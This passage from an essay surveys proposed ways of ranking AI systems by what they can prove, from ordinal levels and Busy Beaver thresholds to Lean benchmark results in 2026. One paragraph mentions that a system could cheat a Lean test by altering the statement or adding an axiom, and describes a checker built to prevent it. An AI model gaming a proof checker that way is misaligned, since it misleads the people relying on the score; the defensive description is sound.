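Growth and the proof-theoretic ordinal can rank theories in opposite orders. W's ordinal is still ε₀, because its new axiom is a true statement of ordinary arithmetic. The theory V from the earlier comparison, PA plus transfinite induction up to ε₀, has the larger ordinal ε₁. But W is far above V by growth, because ZF proves everything V does, and W proves total every function that ZF does, as well as D's.

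One could still assign each theory an ordinal for growth, the first level of the hierarchy that it can't prove total. However, the levels depend on the sequences we choose for the limit ordinals. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* notes that unusual choices can drastically change the hierarchy, and that beyond ε₀ it becomes less and less clear which choices are standard. Comparing the sets of provably total functions directly is safer.

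### Chaitin's limit

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proposed a measure based on how much a theory can prove about short programs. The *complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs, so at least one string of every length has no program shorter than itself. Fewer than 1 string in 500 has a program that is shorter by ten bits or more.

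Chaitin proved that for every consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a number L such that the theory never proves that any particular string has complexity greater than L. To see why, consider a program that lists the theory's theorems until it finds one of the form "string s has complexity greater than L", then prints s and stops. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, apart from the number L. If L is 10,100, writing it takes 14 more bits, so the whole program takes 10,014. If the program ever found such a theorem, it would print s, so the complexity of s would be at most 10,014 and the theorem would be false. The theory could also prove that the program prints s, and would then contradict itself.

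A theory can therefore prove only finitely many statements of the form "this string has no program shorter than itself", because the string in each statement it proves can have at most L bits. Yet infinitely many statements of this form are true.

Chaitin treated the limit as a measure of a theory's power. In his view, axioms contain a certain amount of information, and we can't derive a theorem from them that contains much more. He compared this to trying to get a twenty-pound theorem out of ten pounds of axioms.

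Michiel van Lambalgen (1989) and Panu Raatikainen (1998) rejected this interpretation. One problem is that a theory can need a very long description and still be weak. Suppose we add to PA a new symbol R and a million axioms, each saying whether R holds of a certain number, as decided by a coin toss. Describing this theory takes about a million bits more than describing PA. But any of its theorems that don't mention R are already theorems of PA, so it has the same limit as PA. ZF is far stronger than PA, yet its axioms fit on a page.

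Raatikainen also argued that the value of the limit depends on how we code programs and doesn't reflect the strength of the theory. For example, we can design a programming language in which PA and ZF have the same limit. In this language, the one-bit program `0` searches ZF's theorems for one of the form "string s has complexity greater than 1", where complexity is measured in this language, and prints s if it finds one. Every other program is a `1` followed by a program in some ordinary language.

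If ZF proved such a theorem, the program `0` would print s, and the complexity of s would be 1. So if ZF is consistent, it never proves that any string has complexity greater than 1, and neither does PA. Both theories prove that every string has complexity greater than 0, because every program has at least one bit. So both have a limit of exactly 1.

This language is contrived, and one could reply that we should agree on a normal one. Once the language is fixed, a theory that proves more never has a lower limit, but its limit may be the same. The size of the gap between two limits also still depends on the language we chose.

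### The Busy Beaver threshold

The *Busy Beaver function* gives another limit of this kind. Its definition uses Turing machines that have a finite number of states and a tape of squares, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol on the current square determine whether it stops or, if it continues, what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. There are finitely many machines with a given number of states, from 6,561 with two states to about 17 trillion with five. If we start all the n-state machines on a tape of 0s, some will stop and the rest will run for ever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops.

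If we knew BB(n), we could find out whether a given n-state machine stops by running it for BB(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. Therefore, no program can compute BB(n) for every n.

Theories have a similar limit. Let M be a machine with k states that checks every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose ZF proved that BB(k) is some number b. It could also verify, by a very long calculation, that M is still running after b steps. ZF would then prove that M never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent. So if ZF is consistent and doesn't prove falsehoods about programs, it can't prove the value of BB(k), or of BB(n) for any larger n. A theory's *Busy Beaver threshold* is the smallest n for which it can't prove the value of BB(n).

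The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Allen Brady determined the fourth in 1983, and the fifth took four more decades. An online collaboration called bbchallenge used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to prove that it is 47,176,870. Scott Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* announced the result in 2024, and the collaboration posted a paper about the proof in September 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025). In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, leaving out two difficult machines. The translation was complete by the end of that month, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

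Nobody knows the value of BB(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding it requires settling whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever stops. This problem resembles the unsolved Collatz conjecture that if we keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding 1, we always reach 1. The longest-running six-state machine known to stop was discovered in June 2025. To get a lower bound for its running time, we take a tower of eight 10s, 10^(10^(10^…)), use its value as the height of a second tower of 10s, and use that tower's value as the height of a third. Such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

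ZF's threshold is between 6 and 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The lower figure comes from the proof of BB(5), which is written in Rocq. Rocq's logic has a higher consistency strength than ZF, but the proof uses only techniques that ZF can reproduce. The upper figure comes from a 215-state machine, dated 21 October 2026, that Vladimir Reshetnikov found and formalised in Rocq with Claude's help. Both figures also apply to ZFC, because adding the axiom of choice to ZF doesn't let it prove that any more machines run for ever.

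The upper figure has fallen since 2016, when Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. According to bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, they expected a machine that listed the theorems of ZFC to need a great many states, so they instead used a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. Friedman has not published a proof of the result they relied on. Later machines search for a contradiction directly. The record was 432 states by August 2025, and over ten days in October 2026 it fell from 335 to 215.

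During this time, people found ways to build smaller machines whose behaviour ZFC can't settle, though ZFC did not change. They did this partly by replacing ZFC with simpler theories that are consistent if and only if ZFC is. For example, a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes the theory behind a 230-state machine. The theory seems to need only one axiom schema (a single pattern that generates all its axioms).

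These figures are therefore only upper bounds. ZFC could be unable to settle whether a much smaller machine halts, for reasons unrelated to a search for contradictions. Showing that the threshold is 215 would require settling every 214-state machine within ZFC. Aaronson once conjectured that the threshold is at most 20 for ZF and at most 10 for PA. In a comment on his 2025 post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he said that he had no idea, but guessed that it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9 for ZFC.

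The bounds are little help in comparing theories. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 372-state machine that PA can't settle, but PA also can't settle the smaller 215-state machine, because it can't prove that ZF is consistent. A later post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. ZFC proves that New Foundations is consistent, so this machine doesn't affect ZFC's bound. PA can't prove this, so the machine lowers PA's bound to 192 if the construction is correct. Bounds of 192 for PA and 215 for ZFC don't show that ZFC has the higher threshold.

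The numbers also depend on the type of machine. A machine that can write more than two symbols can often do the same work with fewer states. We could even define a type of machine so that a one-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, which would make ZF's threshold 1. The standard definition is simple enough that nobody suspects it of favouring a particular theory, but it is still a convention, like Chaitin's choice of programming language.

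Even with a fixed type of machine, an agent can reach a high threshold by memorising facts. To settle BB(n), a theory only has to prove, for each n-state machine that runs forever, that it never stops. There are finitely many such machines, so we can add to PA every true statement that a machine with at most 1,000 states never stops, which raises the threshold above ZF's. Nobody knows which statements to add, but some truthful mechanical agent starts from exactly these axioms. It can't prove any function total that PA can't, because each new axiom is only a statement that a program never stops.

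| Axioms added to PA | New provably total functions | Proof-theoretic ordinal | Busy Beaver threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZF is consistent | None | ε₀ | At least ZF's |
| Every halting claim ZF proves is true | Yes, including some beyond ZF | ε₀ | At least ZF's |
| Transfinite induction up to ε₀ | Yes, but none beyond ZF | ε₁ | At most ZF's |
| All true statements that a machine with at most 1,000 states never stops | None | ε₀ | Above ZF's |

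In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Franz Huschenbeth suggested a "Busy Beaver Intelligence Scale" that ranks AI systems by the largest value of the Busy Beaver function they can prove. In another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Bolton Bailey questioned his claim that a theory's threshold is likely to be "quite big", since the threshold for ZF is conjectured to be only 20. Huschenbeth replied that he meant big for measuring intelligence, and that an AI that reached the threshold would be vastly more intelligent than people. This is plausible if the system finds the proofs itself. But the scale has very few usable steps, since mathematicians have settled only five values and the sixth may be out of reach for a long time.

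### Scoring predictors by their opponents' running times

We can also use growth to rank agents by what they do, as in Hibbard's game, where a predictor learns an evader if, from some point on, it matches every choice the evader makes. Hibbard proposed this game in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) as an alternative to the Legg-Hutter measure, which gives less credit for success in more complex environments even though they are usually harder. He also wanted to give agents time to learn before judging them.

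Hibbard's levels come from a list of the *primitive recursive functions*. These are the functions we can compute with ordinary arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Each one eventually stays below some finite level of the fast-growing hierarchy. Hibbard first adjusts each function on the list so that it never decreases. Level m of the game then contains the evaders whose running time eventually stays below the largest of the first m adjusted functions. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

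For any computable time limit, there is a predictor that learns every evader that runs within that limit. In round n, the predictor simulates the first n programs for as long as the limit allows and discards those that conflict with the evader's choices so far. It then copies the next choice of the first remaining program. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, because the mistake rules that program out. Only finitely many programs come before the evader's own, so after finitely many mistakes the predictor is always right.

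The predictor needs far more time than the evaders it learns. Hibbard shows that any predictor whose running time is below some primitive recursive function has a finite score, because an evader with enough time can simulate it and do the opposite of what it predicts. He concludes that computing resources are one important part of an agent's intelligence on this measure. However, the score does not depend on how long learning takes, so a predictor can make a trillion mistakes without lowering its score.

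Partly for this reason, Hibbard added a version for finite-state machines. It scores a predictor by the largest m for which the predictor learns every evader with at most m states, and records the round after which the predictor makes no more mistakes against any of them. Every finite-state predictor gets a finite score, and there is no highest score.

In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard separate the original measure into two ideas: scoring predictors by how fast the running times of the evaders they learn can grow, and measuring that growth by position on a particular list of functions. They criticise the list because a one-point increase in score is a poor guide to how much harder the additional evaders are. They also show, by an argument much like the one about ordinal levels, that no program can always determine which of two predictors has the higher score.

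Several of their variants replace the list with another measure of growth. One uses *Big-O notation*, which computer scientists use to describe running times. A function is O(f) if, from some point on, it is at most a fixed multiple of f, so 5n² + 3n is O(n²) and also O(n³). A predictor gets the label O(f) if it learns every evader whose running time is O(f). Each predictor gets many labels, which the variant doesn't combine into one score.

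Big-O labels make very fine distinctions, but they leave some predictors unranked. Suppose f is far larger than g on even numbers and far smaller on odd ones. Then neither function is O of the other. If the differences are large enough, a predictor designed for f can fail against an evader that uses its extra time in the odd rounds, and a predictor designed for g can fail in the even rounds. Each predictor then has a label that the other lacks.

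Other variants use ordinals. One uses the levels of the fast-growing hierarchy up to ε₀. Another uses a *slow-growing hierarchy*, which adds only 1 at each successor level instead of applying the previous function n times. Its level ω is the function n, level ω² is n², and level ω^ω is nⁿ. Level ε₀ reaches towers of exponents, which puts it between levels 3 and 4 of the fast-growing hierarchy. The slow hierarchy separates predictors more finely, while the fast one can rank more capable predictors. The same predictor may score ε₀ on the slow hierarchy and about 3 on the fast one, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing which hierarchy was used.

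A further variant can compare any two growth rates. It ranks one function above another if the set of whole numbers n at which the first is larger is decisive, according to a fixed rule about which infinite sets are decisive. Logicians have proved that suitable rules exist but that no one can exhibit one explicitly. For the functions f and g above, the rule has to make either the even numbers or the odd numbers decisive, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice that nobody can write down.

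*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* also connects these scores with what an agent can prove. An agent told to play the game could list all the functions it knows to be total and use each in turn as a time limit, moving on whenever its predictions fail. Its score would then depend on which functions it can prove to be total. An agent that knew what W proves would learn more evaders than one that knew what V proves, even though V has the larger proof-theoretic ordinal.

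According to the paper, an intelligent agent would plausibly use this strategy or an equivalent one, but the game doesn't require proofs. For example, a predictor that uses level ε₀ as its time limit learns every evader that stays within that limit, even if the predictor can prove only what PA proves, and PA can't prove that the calculation of the limit always halts.

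## What the idealising assumptions do to the ranking

Alexander's agents have unlimited time, draw every logical conclusion and never state a falsehood. They also stop learning when the test begins, obey the order to list what they know, and use a language that someone else chose. We can drop these assumptions one at a time and see how much of the ranking is left.

### Unlimited time

Suppose two agents start from the axioms of ZF. The first finds its theorems by checking every string of symbols in turn, shortest first. The second is a superb mathematician that proves the important theorems first and the rest later. Both eventually list every theorem of ZF and nothing else, so they have the same ordinal level. They also tie under inclusion and every other comparison that depends only on what an agent eventually proves.

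With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so the first agent would not get through even the very short proofs in the lifetime of the universe. Most people would call the difference between these two agents a difference in intelligence, and the idealisation removes it. Dean and Naibo use Michael Detlefsen's term *discovermental complexity* for the difficulty of finding a proof. An agent's level does not indicate how well it copes with that difficulty.

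Suppose we instead set a deadline and calculate each agent's level from the notations it has listed by then. If A has a higher ideal level than B, A will eventually list a notation for an ordinal at least as large as B's ideal level, and A will be ahead at every deadline after that. So as the deadline gets later, the ranking eventually matches the ideal one.

But no program can always work out how long this takes. To show this, we can adapt the earlier argument about comparing levels, using an agent that repeats each of F's statements a moment after F lists it. If and only if a program M stops, the agent also lists the statement that L is a notation. It can get ahead of F only by adding this statement, so if we could compute a deadline by which the higher-ranked agent must be ahead, we could find out whether M stops. Until the higher-ranked agent gets ahead, the ranking can be completely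 misleading. An agent that lists nothing for a trillion years can have a higher ideal level than one that lists a notation for ε₀ in the first second.

### Short proofs

Short proofs help under a deadline, and an added axiom can make proofs much shorter. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) traces the study of this effect to Gödel. His speed-up theorem shows that a stronger theory can shorten proofs of theorems that the weaker theory also proves, by amounts that no computable function bounds.

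Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved a version of this result for a single added axiom, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of it. The paper measures a proof's size by its code number, which is roughly 2ⁿ for a proof of n characters. In its example, adding the axiom reduces the code number of some theorem's shortest proof to less than the logarithm of its original value. If the shortest proof with the axiom has 1,000 characters, the shortest without it has roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

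Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, and let σ be an axiom that T doesn't prove. No computable function limits how much σ can shorten the proofs of T's theorems. Suppose one did. For any statement φ, "σ or φ" has a short proof from σ. If T also proved "σ or φ" without σ, it would have a proof within the limit, so we could find out whether T proves it by checking every proof up to that length. But T proves "σ or φ" exactly when φ follows from T plus the negation of σ, so we could decide what follows from that theory. No program can do this, because the theory has enough arithmetic and is consistent, given that T doesn't prove σ.

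For a clear disagreement with the ideal ranking, let T be Peano arithmetic (PA) and σ the statement that ZF is consistent. Adding σ to PA doesn't change its proof-theoretic ordinal or its provably total functions, but it enormously shortens the proofs of some of PA's theorems.

The statement "no proof of a contradiction in T has at most n symbols" is a more concrete example. The number of possible proofs to check grows exponentially with n. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, credit Pavel Pudlák with showing that many natural theories can nevertheless prove this statement about themselves with proofs of length polynomial in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) cites a lower bound by Harvey Friedman, under which a proof in T needs at least about n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0.

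An agent that already knows T is consistent only has to substitute n into that general fact, so its proof is about as long as n written in binary, plus a fixed amount. If n were 10¹⁰⁰ and ε were ½, this agent would need 333 digits plus the fixed amount, while an agent with only T's axioms would need around 10⁵⁰ symbols. The gap also gives a roundabout proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T could prove its own consistency, it would have these short proofs too, which Friedman's bound rules out.

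Pudlák conjectures that a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency statements about considerably stronger theories. If he is right, something like the ranking by consistency strength still holds when we count the symbols in proofs, because weaker agents need impractically long proofs even for these finite statements.

Proof length can also separate agents that prove the same things. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports that IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with induction only for simple properties, has super-exponentially shorter proofs of some theorems than primitive recursive arithmetic, a weaker theory, although both have the same provably total functions. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* compares different sets of axioms for a single theory, the arithmetic of addition without multiplication. All the sets have the same consequences, but some give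 much shorter proofs than others.

A ranking by short proofs would therefore put two agents with identical knowledge at different levels. This restores some of the difference between the skilled prover and the brute-force lister, but the result depends on how we write the axioms, as *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) points out. It also depends on which theorems we choose, since an axiom may help with one and not another. Even an axiom that is useless in the ideal ranking may matter here. Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, shows that axioms stating that randomly chosen strings have high complexity don't help prove interesting new theorems, but adds that this could change if we count proof size.

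A short proof is also no use to an agent that can't find it. Adding an axiom never makes a theorem's shortest proof longer, because the old proofs still work. But *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving* (2015) describes an experiment that gave two automatic provers random theorems of propositional logic, with other random valid formulas as extra axioms. With the extra axioms, the provers found longer proofs more often than shorter ones. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP were false, a program could find any proof of n symbols in time polynomial in n, and brute force would be a much smaller handicap.

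### Deductive closure

Under deductive closure, anyone who knows the rules of chess and some basic mathematics knows whether White can force a win. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. The usual formal accounts of knowledge describe only agents that know everything that follows from what they know. Alexander says we should assume closure only in his idealised setting. He assumes it there because he thinks real knowledge is full of "distracting noise and arbitrariness" that would hide its structure.

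Without closure, the ordinal level still exists, because the proof of its existence assumes only that the agent is truthful and mechanical, but the theorem about total endorsement fails. Suppose F has level ω, and A lists correct programs for F's knowledge, the claim that F is truthful, and the rule that a program is a notation if all its outputs are, but never combines them. Then A totally endorses F but lists no notations, so A has level 0, which is lower than F's.

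An agent without closure can even totally endorse itself, which Reinhardt's result rules out for agents with closure. Let it list only the following:

- for every statement φ, "if I know φ, then φ"
- correct statements about which programs print the parts of its own list
- the rule about notations

Everything on this list is true. If it weren't, the shortest false statement would have to be "if I know φ, then φ" for some false φ on the list, but φ is shorter, which is a contradiction. The agent avoids Reinhardt's contradiction only because it never works out what its statements imply. It also endorses itself, which produces an endless chain of endorsement.

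The theorem doesn't need full closure. A ranks above a particular agent B if it draws the few conclusions in the proof for B, even if it misses nearly everything else that follows from what it knows.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, describes a reasoner that lacks closure but still reasons well. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it as a market. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every statement of arithmetic, while a slow process of deduction reveals more and more theorems. The prices act as probabilities. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a bounded amount. A trader could exploit any pattern among the theorems that the prices didn't reflect, so the reasoner has to learn such patterns, often before it has the proofs.

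In the limit, a logical inductor gives every theorem a price of 1, so its certainties are again closed under deduction and, if they are true, have an ordinal level as before. On any particular day, it may give a price of 0.9 to the statement that some program is a notation, and the ordinal level doesn't take such partial confidence into account. We could count every statement with a price above 0.99 as known, but some of these statements may be false.

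### Truthfulness

The level is undefined if an agent wrongly lists even one program as a notation. An agent that makes one such mistake in a trillion claims has no level, just like an agent that guesses at random.

The level requires only the claims about notations to be true, but other false beliefs tend to lead to false claims about notations. Suppose an agent that understands notations believes the false statement that PA is inconsistent. Let R be a program that checks one possible proof in PA and, if it finds no contradiction, prints a copy of itself that checks the next one. The agent expects the search to succeed eventually, so it concludes that R is a notation. But the search never succeeds, so the path of outputs never ends and R is not a notation.

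Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Alexander imagines a well-behaved agent that trusts a badly behaved one. The well-behaved agent works out that the badly behaved one would call a certain program a notation, and repeats the claim.

Ignoring false claims would not repair the definition. An agent that calls every program a notation would then get the highest possible level, because its list would include all the real notations. To prevent this, we would have to penalise errors, and the theory of ordinals gives no rule for how many errors should cancel a step from ω to ω · 2.

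Alexander is more flexible in his paper on defining knowledge. He says one might question even truthfulness when studying artificial general intelligence in full generality, and he uses the axioms of knowledge to classify agents rather than requiring agents to satisfy them. This works for studying knowledge, but the ranking still requires agents to be right about notations.

### Frozen knowledge, obedience and a shared language

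Cutting off an agent's senses hides how well it learns. A new agent that could master a textbook in an hour ranks below a program that already knows one more notation but will never learn anything. If agents can keep learning, their levels change over time and depend on what they encounter. Two agents' levels may then cross repeatedly, so there may be no single answer to which is ahead.

Alexander's theorem makes learning even more important. He notes that it also applies to an agent that rewrites itself. If the agent knows beforehand the new version's code and that it is truthful, the new version ranks below the old one. An agent can therefore raise its level only by gaining outside information or by making a change that it can't fully vouch for in advance.

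Assuming that the agent is obedient means treating anything it doesn't say as something it doesn't know. Alexander's argument that his definition matches a machine's own sense of "know" relies on this assumption. If a truthful agent may withhold some of what it knows, its list gives only a lower bound on the level of its knowledge. He also assumes that the agent would willingly recite prime numbers forever without errors, whereas a person would get tired and make mistakes.

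Knowledge that the shared language can't express doesn't count towards the ranking. The result also depends on vocabulary, because an agent that has never heard of ordinals may have level 0 however able it is. Alexander acknowledges that some very intelligent people don't know what ordinals are, and suggests adding a definition of ordinals to the order. That could raise an agent's level from 0 to something very large without making it any more capable.

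### Wang's objection

Pei Wang made a more general objection in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2007), twelve years before Alexander published his measure. Wang was replying to philosophers who used Gödel's theorems to argue that machines can't match the human mind. He argued that they wrongly treated an intelligent system as an axiomatic system, which has fixed true axioms, fixed rules that preserve truth, and guaranteed consistency.

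Wang contrasts this with an *open* system, which keeps receiving knowledge from its environment. It draws plausible conclusions that new information may overturn, and its beliefs may contradict one another. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such a system directly, though the system may contain an axiomatic part.

A list of the facts a system knows can leave out how it learns. In Wang's example, a system answers a problem badly, learns for a while, and then answers it better. It follows a fixed procedure for learning but has none for solving the problem. A list of what it knows on a given day would include that day's answer but might omit the procedure that improved it.

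Wang also points out that mathematical reasoning treats time and memory as irrelevant as long as they are finite, whereas he thinks intelligence is largely about coping when they run short. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he says the field should aim for systems that adapt to their environment and can work with insufficient knowledge and resources, the conditions that Alexander's idealisation removes.

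Alexander accepts much of this. Citing Wang, he says it would be a mistake to identify real agents with what they know, and he isolates them for that reason. He replies that mathematical knowledge is still at least one important aspect of intelligence. This is a reasonable defence of studying mathematical knowledge, but a weaker defence of the ranking, because the brute-force lister and the skilled prover tie even though they differ greatly in mathematical ability.

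His other reply is that idealised agents are like the frictionless planes of physics. He takes this comparison from Ben Goertzel, who describes studying a simplified case first in the hope of understanding realistic cases later.

### When the assumptions nearly hold

A frictionless plane is a useful idealisation because a block on ice behaves almost as the theory predicts. If we halve the friction, the block loses speed half as quickly. For the analogy with friction to support the ranking, Alexander's results should nearly hold for agents that nearly meet his conditions.

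Some results still hold without the idealising assumptions. A designer that endorses its successor can find a notation for the successor's level in a few steps of reasoning, without running the successor's code, so even a slow designer could do it.

But the theorem is very sensitive to what the designer knows about the successor's truthfulness. Take the earlier designer that knows what F knows and builds G, and suppose it is 99.9% sure that L is a notation, which is the statement it adds. It is then 99.9% sure that G is truthful, so it nearly endorses G. Yet G still ranks above it, and would even if the designer were 99.9999% sure. This is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion for full endorsement.

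Löb's theorem, which limits how far a theory can trust its own proofs, is a more favourable test. The original theorem allows proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version that limits their length.

Suppose there is a statement p(k) for each number k, and f(k) is a limit on the number of characters in a proof. Suppose also that a theory proves, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)". By Critch's theorem, there is then a number k̂ such that the theory proves p(k) for every k above k̂. The limit f must grow fast enough to leave room for proofs about other proofs. Critch estimates that such proofs need only a fixed multiple of the original length in practical systems. If so, any computable f that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k grows fast enough.

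Critch applies this to the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In his version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

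Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One would expect both searches to fail, since each seems to depend on the other succeeding first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument. To see why they cooperate, let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The theory can prove this implication for every k, so the bounded theorem implies that p(k) is true for all large enough k.

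The same conclusion holds for FairBots that can search for ever, so here an idealised result carries over to programs that always finish. But if k is too small, both programs defect, and the idealised result is wrong about them, not just less accurate. Critch showed that k̂ exists but didn't calculate it, and his theorem doesn't rule out a value too large for any physical computer.

Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols a system might need to prove P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P" in k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much computation the argument requires.

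Levine also asks for an explicit k̂ for two FairBots in a specific proof system. This first requires showing that the system can prove the facts about growth that Critch's theorem uses, since a theory may be unable to prove that one function eventually exceeds another even when it does. Levine suggests starting by programming the proof search in a weak system, recording the smallest k at which two given agents cooperate, and checking whether this k grows polynomially with the length of their code.

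## Comparing present AI systems by machine-checked proofs

Critch's FairBots search only for proofs up to a fixed number of characters. Tests of present AI systems also set limits, usually in dollars or hours. Each test has a fixed list of statements, a budget for each statement, and a program that accepts or rejects the proofs the system submits. The score is the share of statements for which the system submits an accepted proof within the budget. This makes "can prove" measurable, and anyone who can afford to run the test can repeat it.

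### From a statement to an accepted proof

Most of these tests use the proof assistant Lean. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) shows how Lean works with a small theorem about whole numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1.

In a test, the organisers write the statement in Lean. The statement introduces a, b and c as whole numbers, names the two assumptions `h1` and `h2`, and ends with the claim. The organisers then write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the system has to replace it with a proof.

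The proof uses two facts from Lean's library. The first, `Nat.le_trans`, is that x ≤ y and y ≤ z together give x ≤ z. Applying it to `h1` and `h2` gives a ≤ c. The second, `Nat.le_succ_of_le`, then gives a ≤ c + 1.

Lean treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. `Nat.le_trans` is a function that takes a proof of x ≤ y and a proof of y ≤ z and returns a proof of x ≤ z. The whole proof amounts to the program `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h1 h2)`, and checking the proof means checking that this program has the right type. If a system wrote `h1` and `h2` in the wrong order, the types wouldn't match, and Lean would reject the proof.

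People and AI systems rarely write such programs directly. They write commands called *tactics*, which Lean uses to build the program. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, then checks only the finished program. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make Lean accept a false theorem, as long as the kernel is correct.

A system could still cheat by changing the statement or by adding an axiom that implies it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, guards against both with a checker that builds the theorem from a stored copy of the statement and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. One is a version of the axiom of choice. The other two make statements equal if they imply each other, and let us treat related objects as equal, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. This restriction would disqualify agent B, which overtook agent A in the ideal rankings by adopting an extra axiom.

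### Results on formal mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found Lean proofs for three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some of the proof searches took days.

Progress since then is easiest to follow on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In February 2026, *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported solving 25 problems, then the best result for small language models. Larger systems had already solved far more. *Beyond the Library* (2026) lists 581 for Seed-Prover 1.5, which was allowed up to ten days of computing on a specialised chip for each problem. By autumn, several systems had solved all 672. *h1* (2026) credits one such result to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics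 and Software Verification* (2026) reports another, from a single run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| System | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 86.5% | about $168, estimated from its computing budget |
| Aleph Prover, earlier result | 75.8% | $23 |
| Aleph Prover, later result | 94% | $54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | $44.50 |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT with Opus 5 | 100% | $4.72 |

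PutnamBench can no longer rank the best systems by the problems they solve. Alexander made the same complaint about Hibbard's measure, because many agents reach its highest level. The remaining differences between the best systems on PutnamBench are in cost, and *h1* warns that not all developers measure cost the same way.

Systems solved some of the last few problems only after people corrected the formal statements. A mistranslated statement can be false, and then no system can prove it.

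Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, tried to avoid such errors in a harder test. They spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand, and then reviewed every statement. When they then used AI models to look for mistakes, they found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In 7 other cases the theorem was false as printed, mostly because a trivial assumption was missing. The team corrected all of these before releasing the test in August 2026.

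By 2 October, developers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. Axiom Prover had proved all 40. A system built on GPT-5.6 Sol had proved 34, and one built on DeepSeek V4 had proved 33. Browning and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled comparison. Developers chose their own budgets and numbers of attempts, people may have helped, and some systems may have had the original papers. Since every theorem already had a published proof, a high score may mostly show skill at translating proofs into Lean.

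Testing discovery requires statements that nobody has proved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a list of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered significant and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and either a proof or a disproof counts.

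OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, although GPT-5.6 Sol ties for first place on PutnamBench.

A system can also find a proof and still score nothing, because writing the proof in Lean may take more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper cited a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

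### Proofs about programs

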